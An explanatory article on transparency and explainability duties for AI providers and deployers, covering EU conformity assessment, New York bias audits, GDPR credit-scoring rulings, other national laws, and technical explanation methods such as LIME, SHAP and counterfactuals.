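# Transparency and explainability requirements for AI providers: conformity assessment before release and independent audit after it

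## What are conformity assessment, audit and assurance?

Transparency and explainability requirements are legal duties to disclose how an AI system works and, under some laws, to give reasons for what it produces. They apply to providers, the organisations that develop an AI system, or have it developed, and supply it under their own name. Some also apply to deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. A company's account of its own software can be plausible but false, so many of these laws also call for a check. In the European Union, this check is a conformity assessment, which takes place before the system goes on sale. Other lawmakers have chosen audits, which most people think of as examinations by an outsider of a system already in use.

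Suppose a company sells employers a tool for ranking CVs. When 400 people apply for a job, the tool scores and sorts their CVs. A recruiter reads the top 30, and everyone else receives a form letter, including an applicant whom the tool ranked 212th.

The provider wants to know whether the tool does what its sales material promises and is legal to sell. The employer wants to know whether the top-ranked applicants would do the job well, how much better a score of 71 is than a 68, and which sorts of CV the tool handles badly. The applicant wants to know why she came 212th, and whether the reason is a fact about her or a page layout that the software misread. A public authority wants to know whether the tool puts women or ethnic minorities at a disadvantage across all the employers that use it, and whether it can rely on the provider's documentation to find this out. The Future of Life Institute's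 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a non-profit group's online edition of the July 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act, gives the current rule, which requires the provider to write its technical documentation so that authorities can assess from it whether the system complies.

### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Transparency means making information available about a system's purpose, data, performance, limits and use. Explainability means being able to give people understandable reasons for a system's outputs. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) make a similar distinction in *Can AI be Auditable?* and note that people often conflate the two.

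Writers use "interpretability" in two senses and do not always say which they mean. It can mean the degree to which a person can follow how a model works. A tool that awards two points for each year of experience and five for a degree is highly interpretable in this sense because the recruiter could recalculate any score by hand, whereas a neural network with millions of numerical weights is not. Interpretability can also mean the degree to which a person reads the output correctly. For example, a recruiter who sees a score of 71 needs to know whether it means a 71 per cent chance of success in the job or a position relative to the other applicants. A clear user manual can explain this even when nobody can follow the model itself.

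Suppose the provider of the CV tool documents it fully. The file covers the tool's purpose, the source of the training CVs, how often its ranking agrees with that of experienced recruiters, how the results differ between men and women, and where it tends to go wrong. This information makes the tool transparent, but it describes the tool's behaviour over many CVs and does not explain the applicant's own result. She could read the whole file without learning whether a gap in her employment, a missing keyword or the name of her university put her in 212th place.

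For hiring tools, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Employers must also disclose, on their website or on written request, what type of data the tool collects and from what source. The law does not require anyone to give a reason for a rejection. The city's implementing rule includes a worked example of the statistics that employers must publish, in which a CV-screening tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48 per cent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 per cent). These figures are useful to an authority or a cautious employer, but they do not explain why the tool passed over any particular one of the 626 women it did not select.

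The employer could write to the applicant that she has too little management experience. That explanation is faithful if her lack of experience is what lowered her score. If the tool lowered it for another reason, the explanation is wrong, even though it is plausible and easy to understand. She cannot tell from the letter whether the explanation is faithful, so someone with access to the tool would have to test it.

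### The vocabulary of checking

Conformity assessment is the broadest term for such a test. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, defines it as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The requirements may come from a regulation or a standard, and may be detailed or general. The EU AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. A system is high-risk because of its use, as in hiring or credit scoring, or its role in the safety of a product.

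An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria. Definitions differ on whether it must be independent. Verma and colleagues require independence, but ISO/IEC does not. For example, ISO/IEC counts an internal audit as the company checking itself even when a hired consultant carries it out. The wider definition is more convenient because it does not specify who does the audit.

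Assurance, loosely, is the confidence that a check gives to people who were not present at it. An assurance engagement is an audit-like examination that ends in a formal conclusion with a stated level of confidence. The conclusion is written for people outside the company under examination, typically someone like an employer deciding whether to buy the CV tool. British usage of "assurance" can be looser still. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) mentions that the UK government's advisory body on data ethics counted impact assessments and certification among its "assurance techniques".

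Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets the requirements. When a provider makes the same statement about its own product, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. So the company behind the CV tool can declare that the tool conforms but cannot certify it. Neither statement is a legal guarantee by itself.

These terms overlap a good deal because they name different stages of the same work. In the ISO/IEC scheme, somebody collects material about the product and evaluates it by testing, inspection or audit. Somebody then reviews whether that evidence is good enough, makes a decision and issues a statement. An audit can thus be one step in a conformity assessment that ends with a certificate. Mökander and colleagues define auditing more broadly, as any structured process that compares an entity's behaviour with relevant norms. This lets them read the whole EU scheme as a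 system of AI auditing "albeit in other words". They were writing about the 2021 draft of the Act, but the observation also holds for the final version.

An audit also does not require an explainable system. An auditor can feed ten thousand CVs to a screening tool and compare the scores of men and women without knowing how the tool produces them. Verma and colleagues treat auditability, meaning whether a system can be independently evaluated, as separate from transparency and explainability, although they think both make an audit more effective. A tool can pass a competent audit of its selection rates without the auditor examining any explanations, so audits will not necessarily lead to better ones.

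### Who checks, and when

Because the names overlap, it is safer to sort checks by whether they happen before or after release and whether the provider or an outsider carries them out. An outsider here is anyone the provider does not control. That includes a buyer testing the product for its own purposes (a second party in ISO/IEC terms) and an assessor with no stake in using it (a third party). It does not include a consultant the provider hires and directs.

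Under the AI Act, the CV tool's provider, for example, must check the tool before release through internal control, which is conformity assessment without an outside assessor. *Annex VI*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements, and verify that the design process and the plans for later monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

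A notified body must assess some biometric systems, such as high-risk face recognition, before release. A notified body is an independent organisation that a state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under EU law. Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online text, a provider of such a system may choose internal control only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards (European standards that bring a legal presumption of conformity) or official specifications that stand in for them. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. Under *Annex VII*, in the same text, the notified body keeps the quality management system under surveillance after release.

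The Act requires providers to monitor their own systems after release. The provider of the CV tool would have to collect and analyse evidence of how it performs once employers are using it. Mökander and colleagues consider this monitoring a necessary complement to the earlier assessment, especially for systems that keep learning after sale.

An outsider can check a system after release even when no law requires it. In a well-known case from 2016, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Verma and colleagues cite this as an audit that revealed systemic racial bias against defendants of colour.

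| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| **By the provider** | Internal control of a CV-ranking tool (EU AI Act) | Post-market monitoring of the same tool (EU AI Act) |
| **By an outsider** | Notified body's assessment of a face-recognition system (EU AI Act) | ProPublica's examination of COMPAS |

Of these, only the COMPAS study is a completed check. The EU duties have not yet started. The law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* that the 2026 amendments moved the high-risk obligations for employment and biometric systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the harmonised standards were late.

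The usual way of putting the choice, conformity assessment before release or independent audit after it, treats timing and independence as one thing. The European Commission's text prescribes internal control for hiring systems such as the CV tool, without the independent examiner that the usual wording can lead readers to expect. The same procedure applies to seven of the eight areas of use that the Act lists as high-risk, with biometrics the exception. *Recital 125* of the same text calls assessment by the provider the "general rule" for systems that are not tied to regulated products. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the product's own legislation, which often does require a notified body. There is no count of actual assessments because the duty has not begun. Even specialists get the rule for hiring wrong. Verma and colleagues list employment among the areas in which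 notified bodies evaluate systems before deployment.

Independent audits can also come before use, as New York City's bias audit does. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the enforcing agency's guidance, states that an independent auditor must complete the audit before an employer uses the tool, and that the employer may rely on it for only one year. Continued use therefore requires further audits. "Before" is ambiguous here, because an employer using a tool for the first time may rely on an audit of data from other employers who already use it. Such an audit comes before that employer's first use but after the provider has released the tool. Statements about timing need to specify whose first use they refer to.

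Who does a check and when they do it both affect what they can find. Mökander and colleagues point out that outside auditors reduce a company's temptation to report favourably on itself, but often lack access to its internal processes. Internal auditors have that access, but there is a greater risk that they will collude with the people whose work they examine. Before release, an assessor can study the CV tool's design, code and test results, but its effects on real applicants only show up later.

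Each of these laws has to specify what the company must explain, who checks that the explanation is true, and when. For the CV tool, New York's law requires the employer to disclose what the tool assesses and how selection rates compare between groups. An independent auditor calculates those rates before the tool is used and every year after that. The law doesn't require anyone to give a reason for a rejection, so no one checks the reasons. Under the EU's internal control, the documentation covers far more of the system, but the company that wrote it also examines it before sale.

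## Why do so many laws require AI decisions to be explained?

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The credit agency behind the check, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her indicated very good credit standing, which did not explain the refusal. Her complaint led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the main judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain.

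An explanation of that refusal could serve four purposes. The customer wants to contest the decision, so she needs to know which facts about her counted and what would have changed the result. The phone operator needs to know what a score predicts and for which customers it is unreliable, so that it can use the scores correctly. An authority checking whether the agency complies with the law needs the data, the calculation and the error rates, however long that makes the explanation. A court settling a dispute needs evidence of what the system did on the day of the refusal, complete enough to test whether the agency's account is true.

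One document could hardly do all four jobs, because a letter short enough for the customer would give the authority almost nothing to check, and the customer could do little with the file the authority needs.

These purposes are older than AI. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, manufacturers have long had to supply instructions with their products, and courts have always needed evidence. Lawmakers in each field extended an existing duty to AI. That is probably much of why the duty to explain is now so common and why its content varies so much between laws.

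### Contesting a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) links explanation to the right to contest a decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may take such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to obtain, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved". These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data. It can be a provider or a deployer.

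Credit scoring exposed a gap in this scheme. After a bank refused her a loan, an applicant asked SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. The bank lacked the information to explain the score. The CJEU (2023) closed the gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The ruling therefore puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score was calculated.

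In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU read Article 15(1)(h) as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

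Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 600, and a credit agency gives an applicant 570. The agency could tell her that it used her payment history, the age of her bank account and her recent changes of address. It could add that the age of her account, one year, lowered her score the most, and that a five-year-old account would have raised it to 610. She could then check those facts, argue that she closed an older account when she moved country, and ask a person to review the decision. This explanation would be more useful to her than the full formula, which would suit a statistician better. A general list of the factors the agency considers would not be enough, because it would not show how the agency applied them to her.

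The SCHUFA case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which applied this standard in late 2025. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the applicant had sought €5,000 and received a score of 85.96 per cent. The court required SCHUFA to rank the factors by their influence on her score and to explain how changes in her data would alter it and why 85.96 per cent counted as a high risk. SCHUFA did not have to disclose its formulas or statistical comparison groups. According to a summary by IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, abstract or general information was not enough.

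German courts have disagreed about who is entitled to an explanation. In *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), the OLG Bamberg, a regional appeal court, held that Article 22 applies only where the automated decision takes legal effect directly, without a third party exercising its own judgment in between, and that creating or passing on a score is not enough.

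The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, took a middle position on 21 October 2026. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the four claimants had already received tables of their scores and of the types of data used, but wanted to see the method behind the scores. The court partly set aside the judgments in their favour and sent all four cases back to Dresden (n-tv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the test is whether a company's decision on the contract depended substantially on the score.

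Rejected customers can rarely find out how a bank reached its decision, so the court also eased their burden of proof. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, explains that if SCHUFA transmits a score and a refusal follows shortly afterwards, courts will presume that the score caused it. Hubrig welcomes this presumption but objects that people can now look into the method only after it has harmed them. This is a strong objection, since an error can stay in someone's score for years before it loses them a flat. Still, the restriction follows fairly naturally from the CJEU's view that the right exists to help people contest decisions, since they have nothing to contest until a decision has been made about them. The four cases concerned information that SCHUFA had given out in 2023, before a new provision on scoring took effect in Germany's data protection act on 20 November 2026.

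US credit law requires less. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The duty falls on the lender, which is a deployer if it bought the model, and covers decisions made by people as well as by software. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the position that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from this duty.

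California's privacy regulator has written rules closer to the GDPR. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must notify consumers before using such technology. If a consumer asks, the business must explain the technology's logic clearly enough for them to understand how it processed their information, and tell them the outcome and how the business used the output. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these requirements.

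Colorado's new law takes effect on the same day, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It applies where automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, which can include decisions formally made by a person. After an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it. The deployer must also provide a simple way to ask for more information about the technology and the data, and explain the rights to correct inaccurate data and request human review, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The news aggregator Particle News reports a 30-day deadline for the explanation.

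Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed areas of use, other than critical infrastructure. People whom the decision affects significantly and, in their view, adversely can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it also covers decisions by a recruiter who reads a system's score and then decides. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

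### Using the output correctly

The SCHUFA applicant's score of 85.96 per cent also shows why deployers need explanations. According to PPC Land, the bank had commissioned a special scorecard for a loan that attracted riskier borrowers than usual, and on it that score meant "significantly increased to high risk". A clerk who did not know this could mistake 85.96 per cent for a good mark, and misread every other score too, even if the model had no fault.

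Article 13 of the AI Act makes the provider responsible for addressing this problem. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy, when it may create risks and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must include, only "where applicable", information that helps explain particular outputs. A provider could therefore probably comply by explaining the scores in general, even if the tool gives no reasons for any individual score.

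Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, an employer that bought a CV-ranking tool must explain the main elements of its decision to a rejected applicant. But the provider knows how the tool ranks people, and Article 13 may not require it to give the employer enough information to explain that applicant's case. This recreates part of the gap that the CJEU closed for credit scores. An employer would be wise to secure the information in its purchase contract. The Act's duties on such systems do not apply yet, so no court has had to decide how the two articles fit together.

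Colorado also requires both developers and deployers to document and communicate the categories of training data, the system's constraints and the inputs to decisions, according to a law firm article on Mondaq.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines several purposes in one duty. According to Cooley (2026), businesses that develop "high-impact" AI, or offer products and services built on it, must provide a "meaningful explanation" of the outcomes, the key criteria and principles behind them, and a summary of the training data. High-impact AI includes systems used in hiring and loan screening. The criteria would help a rejected borrower, while the training-data summary would mostly interest a business choosing a system or an official checking one. The duty applies only as far as is technically possible, whereas the CJEU allows no such exception for complexity.

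### Checking compliance

An authority can ask for far more than a customer can. The AI Act requires the provider's technical documentation to describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. If the documentation and tests prove insufficient, a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, can demand the source code. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain all the information it needs for its work, and its staff must keep what they learn confidential. The information given to these authorities does not have to be concise or easy for a lay person to follow.

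Colorado has largely given up on this purpose. Its 2024 AI Act would have required impact assessments, risk programmes and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The 2026 law replaces all of these with notices and disclosures, and the 2024 Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Explanations to individuals are a weak substitute, because a woman who receives an accurate explanation of her own rejection cannot tell from it whether the system rejects women more often than men.

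The United Kingdom relies on principles that each regulator applies in its own field. A 2023 government white paper set out five, including "appropriate transparency and explainability". It created no new legal duty for companies, so a bank and a hospital may face quite different expectations. Data protection law, however, is binding. Since February 2026, it has required an organisation that takes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement to give the person affected information about the decision and let them contest it before a human. People also keep the right to ask about the logic involved.

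### Evidence and trade secrets

The Austrian customer had good reason to doubt the agency's account, since the score it showed her did not match the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said that to check it, the customer would need her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. She would also need a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Somebody could then recalculate her score and see whether the agency had treated her like everyone else. The court worried that without some means of checking, a company could give false information and the right would be worthless.

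The CJEU required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which in effect means a faithful explanation, but it did not adopt the expert's list. If the national court confirmed the mismatch, the agency would have to explain how it reached the bad result. The customer cannot test by herself whether that explanation is faithful, so an authority or a court has to check it.

The CJEU requires a company that considers part of an explanation a trade secret to give that information to the competent authority or court. That body weighs the customer's right to know against the company's interest in secrecy and decides, case by case, how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow this. EU trade secrets law also lets courts restrict who reads a document or attends a hearing,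 provided that at least one individual from each side and their lawyers have access.

California, by contrast, lets the business leave trade secrets out of its answer. A consumer who suspects the omitted part matters has to persuade a regulator to investigate.

It is also harder for a company to defend keeping its scoring method secret once it has shown that it can do without secrecy. In April 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score that people can calculate for themselves from twelve published criteria, whereas the old system had more than 250 possible factors. PPC Land reports that the Wiesbaden court took this announcement into account and found no plausible reason to refuse the applicant a detailed explanation of her old score. PwC Legal describes the reform as a direct response to concerns about transparency and data protection. A simpler score will not suit every lender, but it weakens the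 claim that scoring can only work in secret.

Product liability law will soon give people harmed by a product another way to get evidence. EU countries must apply a revised directive, which counts software as a product, to products sold after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers harms such as injury and damage to property, so it would not have helped a customer who was refused a phone contract.

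Holland & Knight (2026) report that Colorado's new law voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of automated decision-making. Deployers and providers therefore each have reason to keep records of their own part in a decision.

### Do the laws agree?

The table sets out the main duties. The laws themselves often use other terms for providers and deployers, such as controller, creditor and developer.

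| Law | Who must explain | What | To whom | On request or always | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Arts 15(1)(h) and 22 | Controller (provider or deployer) | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Affected person | On request, with general information given beforehand | Data protection authority or court, usually after a complaint |
| EU AI Act, Art. 13 | Provider | How to interpret and use the output | Deployer | Always | Usually the provider itself, before release; authorities later |
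| EU AI Act, Art. 86 | Deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Affected person | On request | National authorities, after a complaint |
| US credit law (Regulation B) | Lender (usually the deployer) | Specific principal reasons | Credit applicant | Always, or on request if the lender so chooses | Federal regulators; courts, if the applicant sues |
| California rules | Business using the system (deployer) | Logic, outcome and use of the output | Consumer | Notice always, explanation on request | State privacy agency and Attorney General |
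| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer; provider supplies documentation | The decision and the technology's role in it | Affected person; deployer | Always after an adverse outcome, with more on request | Attorney General |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Provider, and businesses offering services built on the AI | Outcomes, key criteria, summary of training data | Users and affected people | The Act requires a plan for giving explanations | Ministry of Science and ICT |
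| UK data protection law | Controller (provider or deployer) | Information about the decision and the logic involved | Affected person | Decision always, logic on request | Information regulator |

Laws around the world share a vocabulary but differ in what they require, as the applicant whom the CV tool ranked 212th would find. The recruiter read only the top 30 CVs, so no human considered hers.

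In the EU, the applicant has a good argument that the ranking was an automated decision about her. If that argument succeeds, the controller would have to tell her which of her data the tool used and how. Under Article 86, once it applies to her case, the employer would have to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer might say only that "the tool sorted the applications and we read the top 30", which covers the tool's role but not why she came 212th. Colorado requires a description of the decision and the technology's part in it, which could be just as thin, though she could ask for more and request a human review. In California, much would depend on whether the tool "substantially replaced" the recruiter's judgment. Regulation B would not help because she was applying for a job, not credit.

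Remedies differ at least as much. A refused borrower in the United States can sue a lender that fails to give reasons. In Colorado, only the Attorney General can enforce the new law. Under the GDPR, people can complain to an authority, go to court, claim compensation and have a human reconsider some decisions. Regulation B gives no right to reconsideration, so an applicant who learns that "length of residence" counted against her may be able to do little except wait until she has lived at her address longer.

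These laws generally apply to decisions with serious consequences for people, and none of the individual rights in the table entitles the person to the full algorithm. Under these laws, nobody checks whether an individual explanation is true until somebody complains or an authority investigates. Only the explanation required by Article 13 of the AI Act is part of a check before release, and it is meant for the deployer.

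### Was there ever a right to explanation?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that the GDPR offered only a limited right to be informed about how a system works in general, not a right to have a particular decision explained. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not binding by itself. They also pointed out that a right limited to solely automated decisions would exclude many people, since a company could avoid it by adding a nominal human step.

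The CJEU has now rejected the argument that the right does not exist. In *Dun & Bradstreet* it found in Article 15(1)(h) a "genuine right to an explanation", covering both the mechanism and the result in the person's own case. It used recital 71 to interpret the binding article, so the recital's own weakness no longer matters much. The concern about the right's scope has held up better. The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid the rules by having a bank clerk formally make the final decision, but the German courts' dispute was about this same boundary between automated and human decisions. The Commission also proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, so the boundary may move again.

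Two of the same scholars, Wachter and Mittelstadt, proposed with Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018) that companies should tell people what would have had to be different for them to get a better result. The Court's suggestion about varying a person's data, which looks like its preferred remedy, is very close to this proposal. The Court did not address the technical question of whether such an explanation describes a complex model faithfully.

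Edwards and Veale made a more practical objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), warning of a "transparency fallacy" in which the law gives individuals a right that most lack the time, money or expertise to use. They put more hope in duties that do not depend on individual complaints, such as impact assessments and certification. The later rulings do not answer this objection, and the cases, if anything, support it. The SCHUFA applicant asked for an explanation in August 2018, and the judgment requiring the authority to act came more than seven years later.

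## Can a provider explain how its system reached a decision?

Whether a provider can explain the procedure it actually applied, as the CJEU requires, depends mainly on how complex its model is. If a person can work through the model by hand, the provider can explain a decision by showing the calculation. With a more complex model, the provider can estimate which facts about the applicant mattered, but reasonable methods give different answers. A language model can also write out reasons for its output, but these are often unreliable.

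### Models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of a readable model. It uses points to estimate the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. People get a point for having at least two prior arrests and a point for being 18 to 24 at release, and lose a point for being 40 or older. Two more lines add points for other details of the arrest record. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, a risk of 73.1 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a risk of 26.9 per cent. Anyone can redo the sum and see how much age contributed.

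A machine-learning algorithm, not a criminologist, chose these factors and points. Algorithms of this kind typically look for the model with the lowest total of two terms:

error rate + λ × size of the model

The size is the number of rules or factors. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds another rule only if the rule cuts the error on the training data by at least one percentage point.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models like this, because an explanation of an opaque model can never match it completely. If it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are. An explanation can also match the model's output while relying on different features. In US data, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a rule based on race could mimic a model that never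 uses race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it built an approximation of COMPAS that used race and concluded that COMPAS used race too. This criticism concerns how COMPAS calculates its scores and does not address whether those scores put black defendants at a disadvantage.

COMPAS also shows how complexity can lead to errors. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error in their file. Yet three rules did about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

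Rudin suggests that lawmakers could forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

How much accuracy a readable model gives up depends heavily on the data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several kinds of model on seven datasets, using a measure on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, scored 0.701, against 0.716 for XGBoost, a popular opaque method. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974, but a decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a limited loss of accuracy from using readable models in 16 classification tasks from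 biopharmaceutical research. A provider that claims to need an opaque model should therefore be able to show the difference in accuracy on its own data.

Not every model of a supposedly readable type is easy to read. A decision tree, for example, can have hundreds of branches. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, raises the same problem with additive models, which give each factor or pair of factors its own curve or surface. In practice, these curves and surfaces can be so irregular that an expert cannot check them against what is known about the subject. Koike's simpler version was nearly as accurate as the irregular ones. However, simple models can take more work to produce. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, reports that models built to be as brief as possible took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts the extra work and considers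 it a smaller problem than a flawed model.

Complex inputs are a bigger difficulty. Rudin's argument is strongest for data in a table with meaningful columns, and she acknowledges that deep learning has large advantages with images. A CV is free text, so the provider of a CV-ranking tool could use a program to extract years of experience, degrees and management posts, and then add up points for them. The recruiter could check the sum, but the extraction might still be opaque, and an applicant could lose points because of an unusual page layout.

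### Three ways to explain an opaque model

A provider that keeps an opaque model can apply a separate explanation method after each decision.

One approach is **local approximation**, and its best-known version is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. To explain the score of one CV, LIME makes thousands of altered copies, for instance without the degree or with a shorter employment gap. The screening tool scores every copy, and LIME fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. A large negative weight on the employment gap means that, for CVs like this one, a gap lowers the score. Bordt, Finck and colleagues point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that the weights depend on how many copies LIME makes and on what it treats as close. LIME also generates the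 copies at random, so a second run can give different weights.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats the features of a case as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The credit for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

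Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. In a common version of the method, v(S) is the model's average output when the software keeps the applicant's own values for the features in S and takes the rest from a reference population. The second bracket is the change in v from adding feature i to S. The first bracket weights each change so that the result is an average over all possible orders of adding the features.

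Suppose a hiring tool gives an applicant a rejection probability of 0.8 based on two features, a gap in her employment and a lack of management experience. The provider first compares her with all applicants, few of whom have gaps, and then with people returning to work after a break, most of whom have them.

| Features taken from the applicant | Compared with all applicants | Compared with people returning to work |
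|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Credit for A** | **0.4** | **0.1** |
| **Credit for B** | **0.2** | **0.3** |

With two features, each weight is ½, so each feature's credit is a simple average. In the comparison with all applicants, the gap raises the probability by 0.3 if the software adds it first (from 0.2 to 0.5) and by 0.5 if the software adds it second (from 0.3 to 0.8). Its credit is therefore 0.4. Management experience gets the average of 0.1 and 0.3, which is 0.2. The credits add up to 0.6, the difference between the applicant's 0.8 and the population's 0.2.

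In the comparison with people returning to work, the gap adds 0.1 in either order and the lack of management experience adds 0.3. The main reason for the rejection has changed from the gap to her lack of management experience, although the applicant, the model and the decision are the same. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why she did worse than the average applicant and the second explains why she did worse than the average person returning to work. An employer who tells her that the gap was the main reason is comparing her with the average applicant, probably without saying so.

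The same thing can happen with a readable model. For a model that adds up weighted features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average (Thackshanaramana, 2026, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*). Suppose a tool awards two points per year of experience and an applicant has three years. Her experience counts as −4 if the comparison population averages five years, but +2 if it averages two. But here the provider can skip the Shapley values and tell her that she got six points for three years.

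A **counterfactual** is a change to the facts that would have changed the result, such as "with two more years of management experience, you would have been in the top 30". The CJEU suggested this type of explanation for credit profiles. It is easy to understand, and someone with access to the tool can check it by making the change and running the tool again. But there are usually many such changes, and which one is "smallest" depends on how one weighs a year of experience against a degree. In a German credit dataset with 20 features per person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual. A lender could truthfully tell a customer that a higher income would have got her the loan, without mentioning that a different postcode would have too.

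### How often do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods for explaining a model's predictions at work. Of these, 21 said they had often seen the methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the features for some defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. LIME and SHAP, however, largely agreed about which regions of a photograph mattered.

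The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

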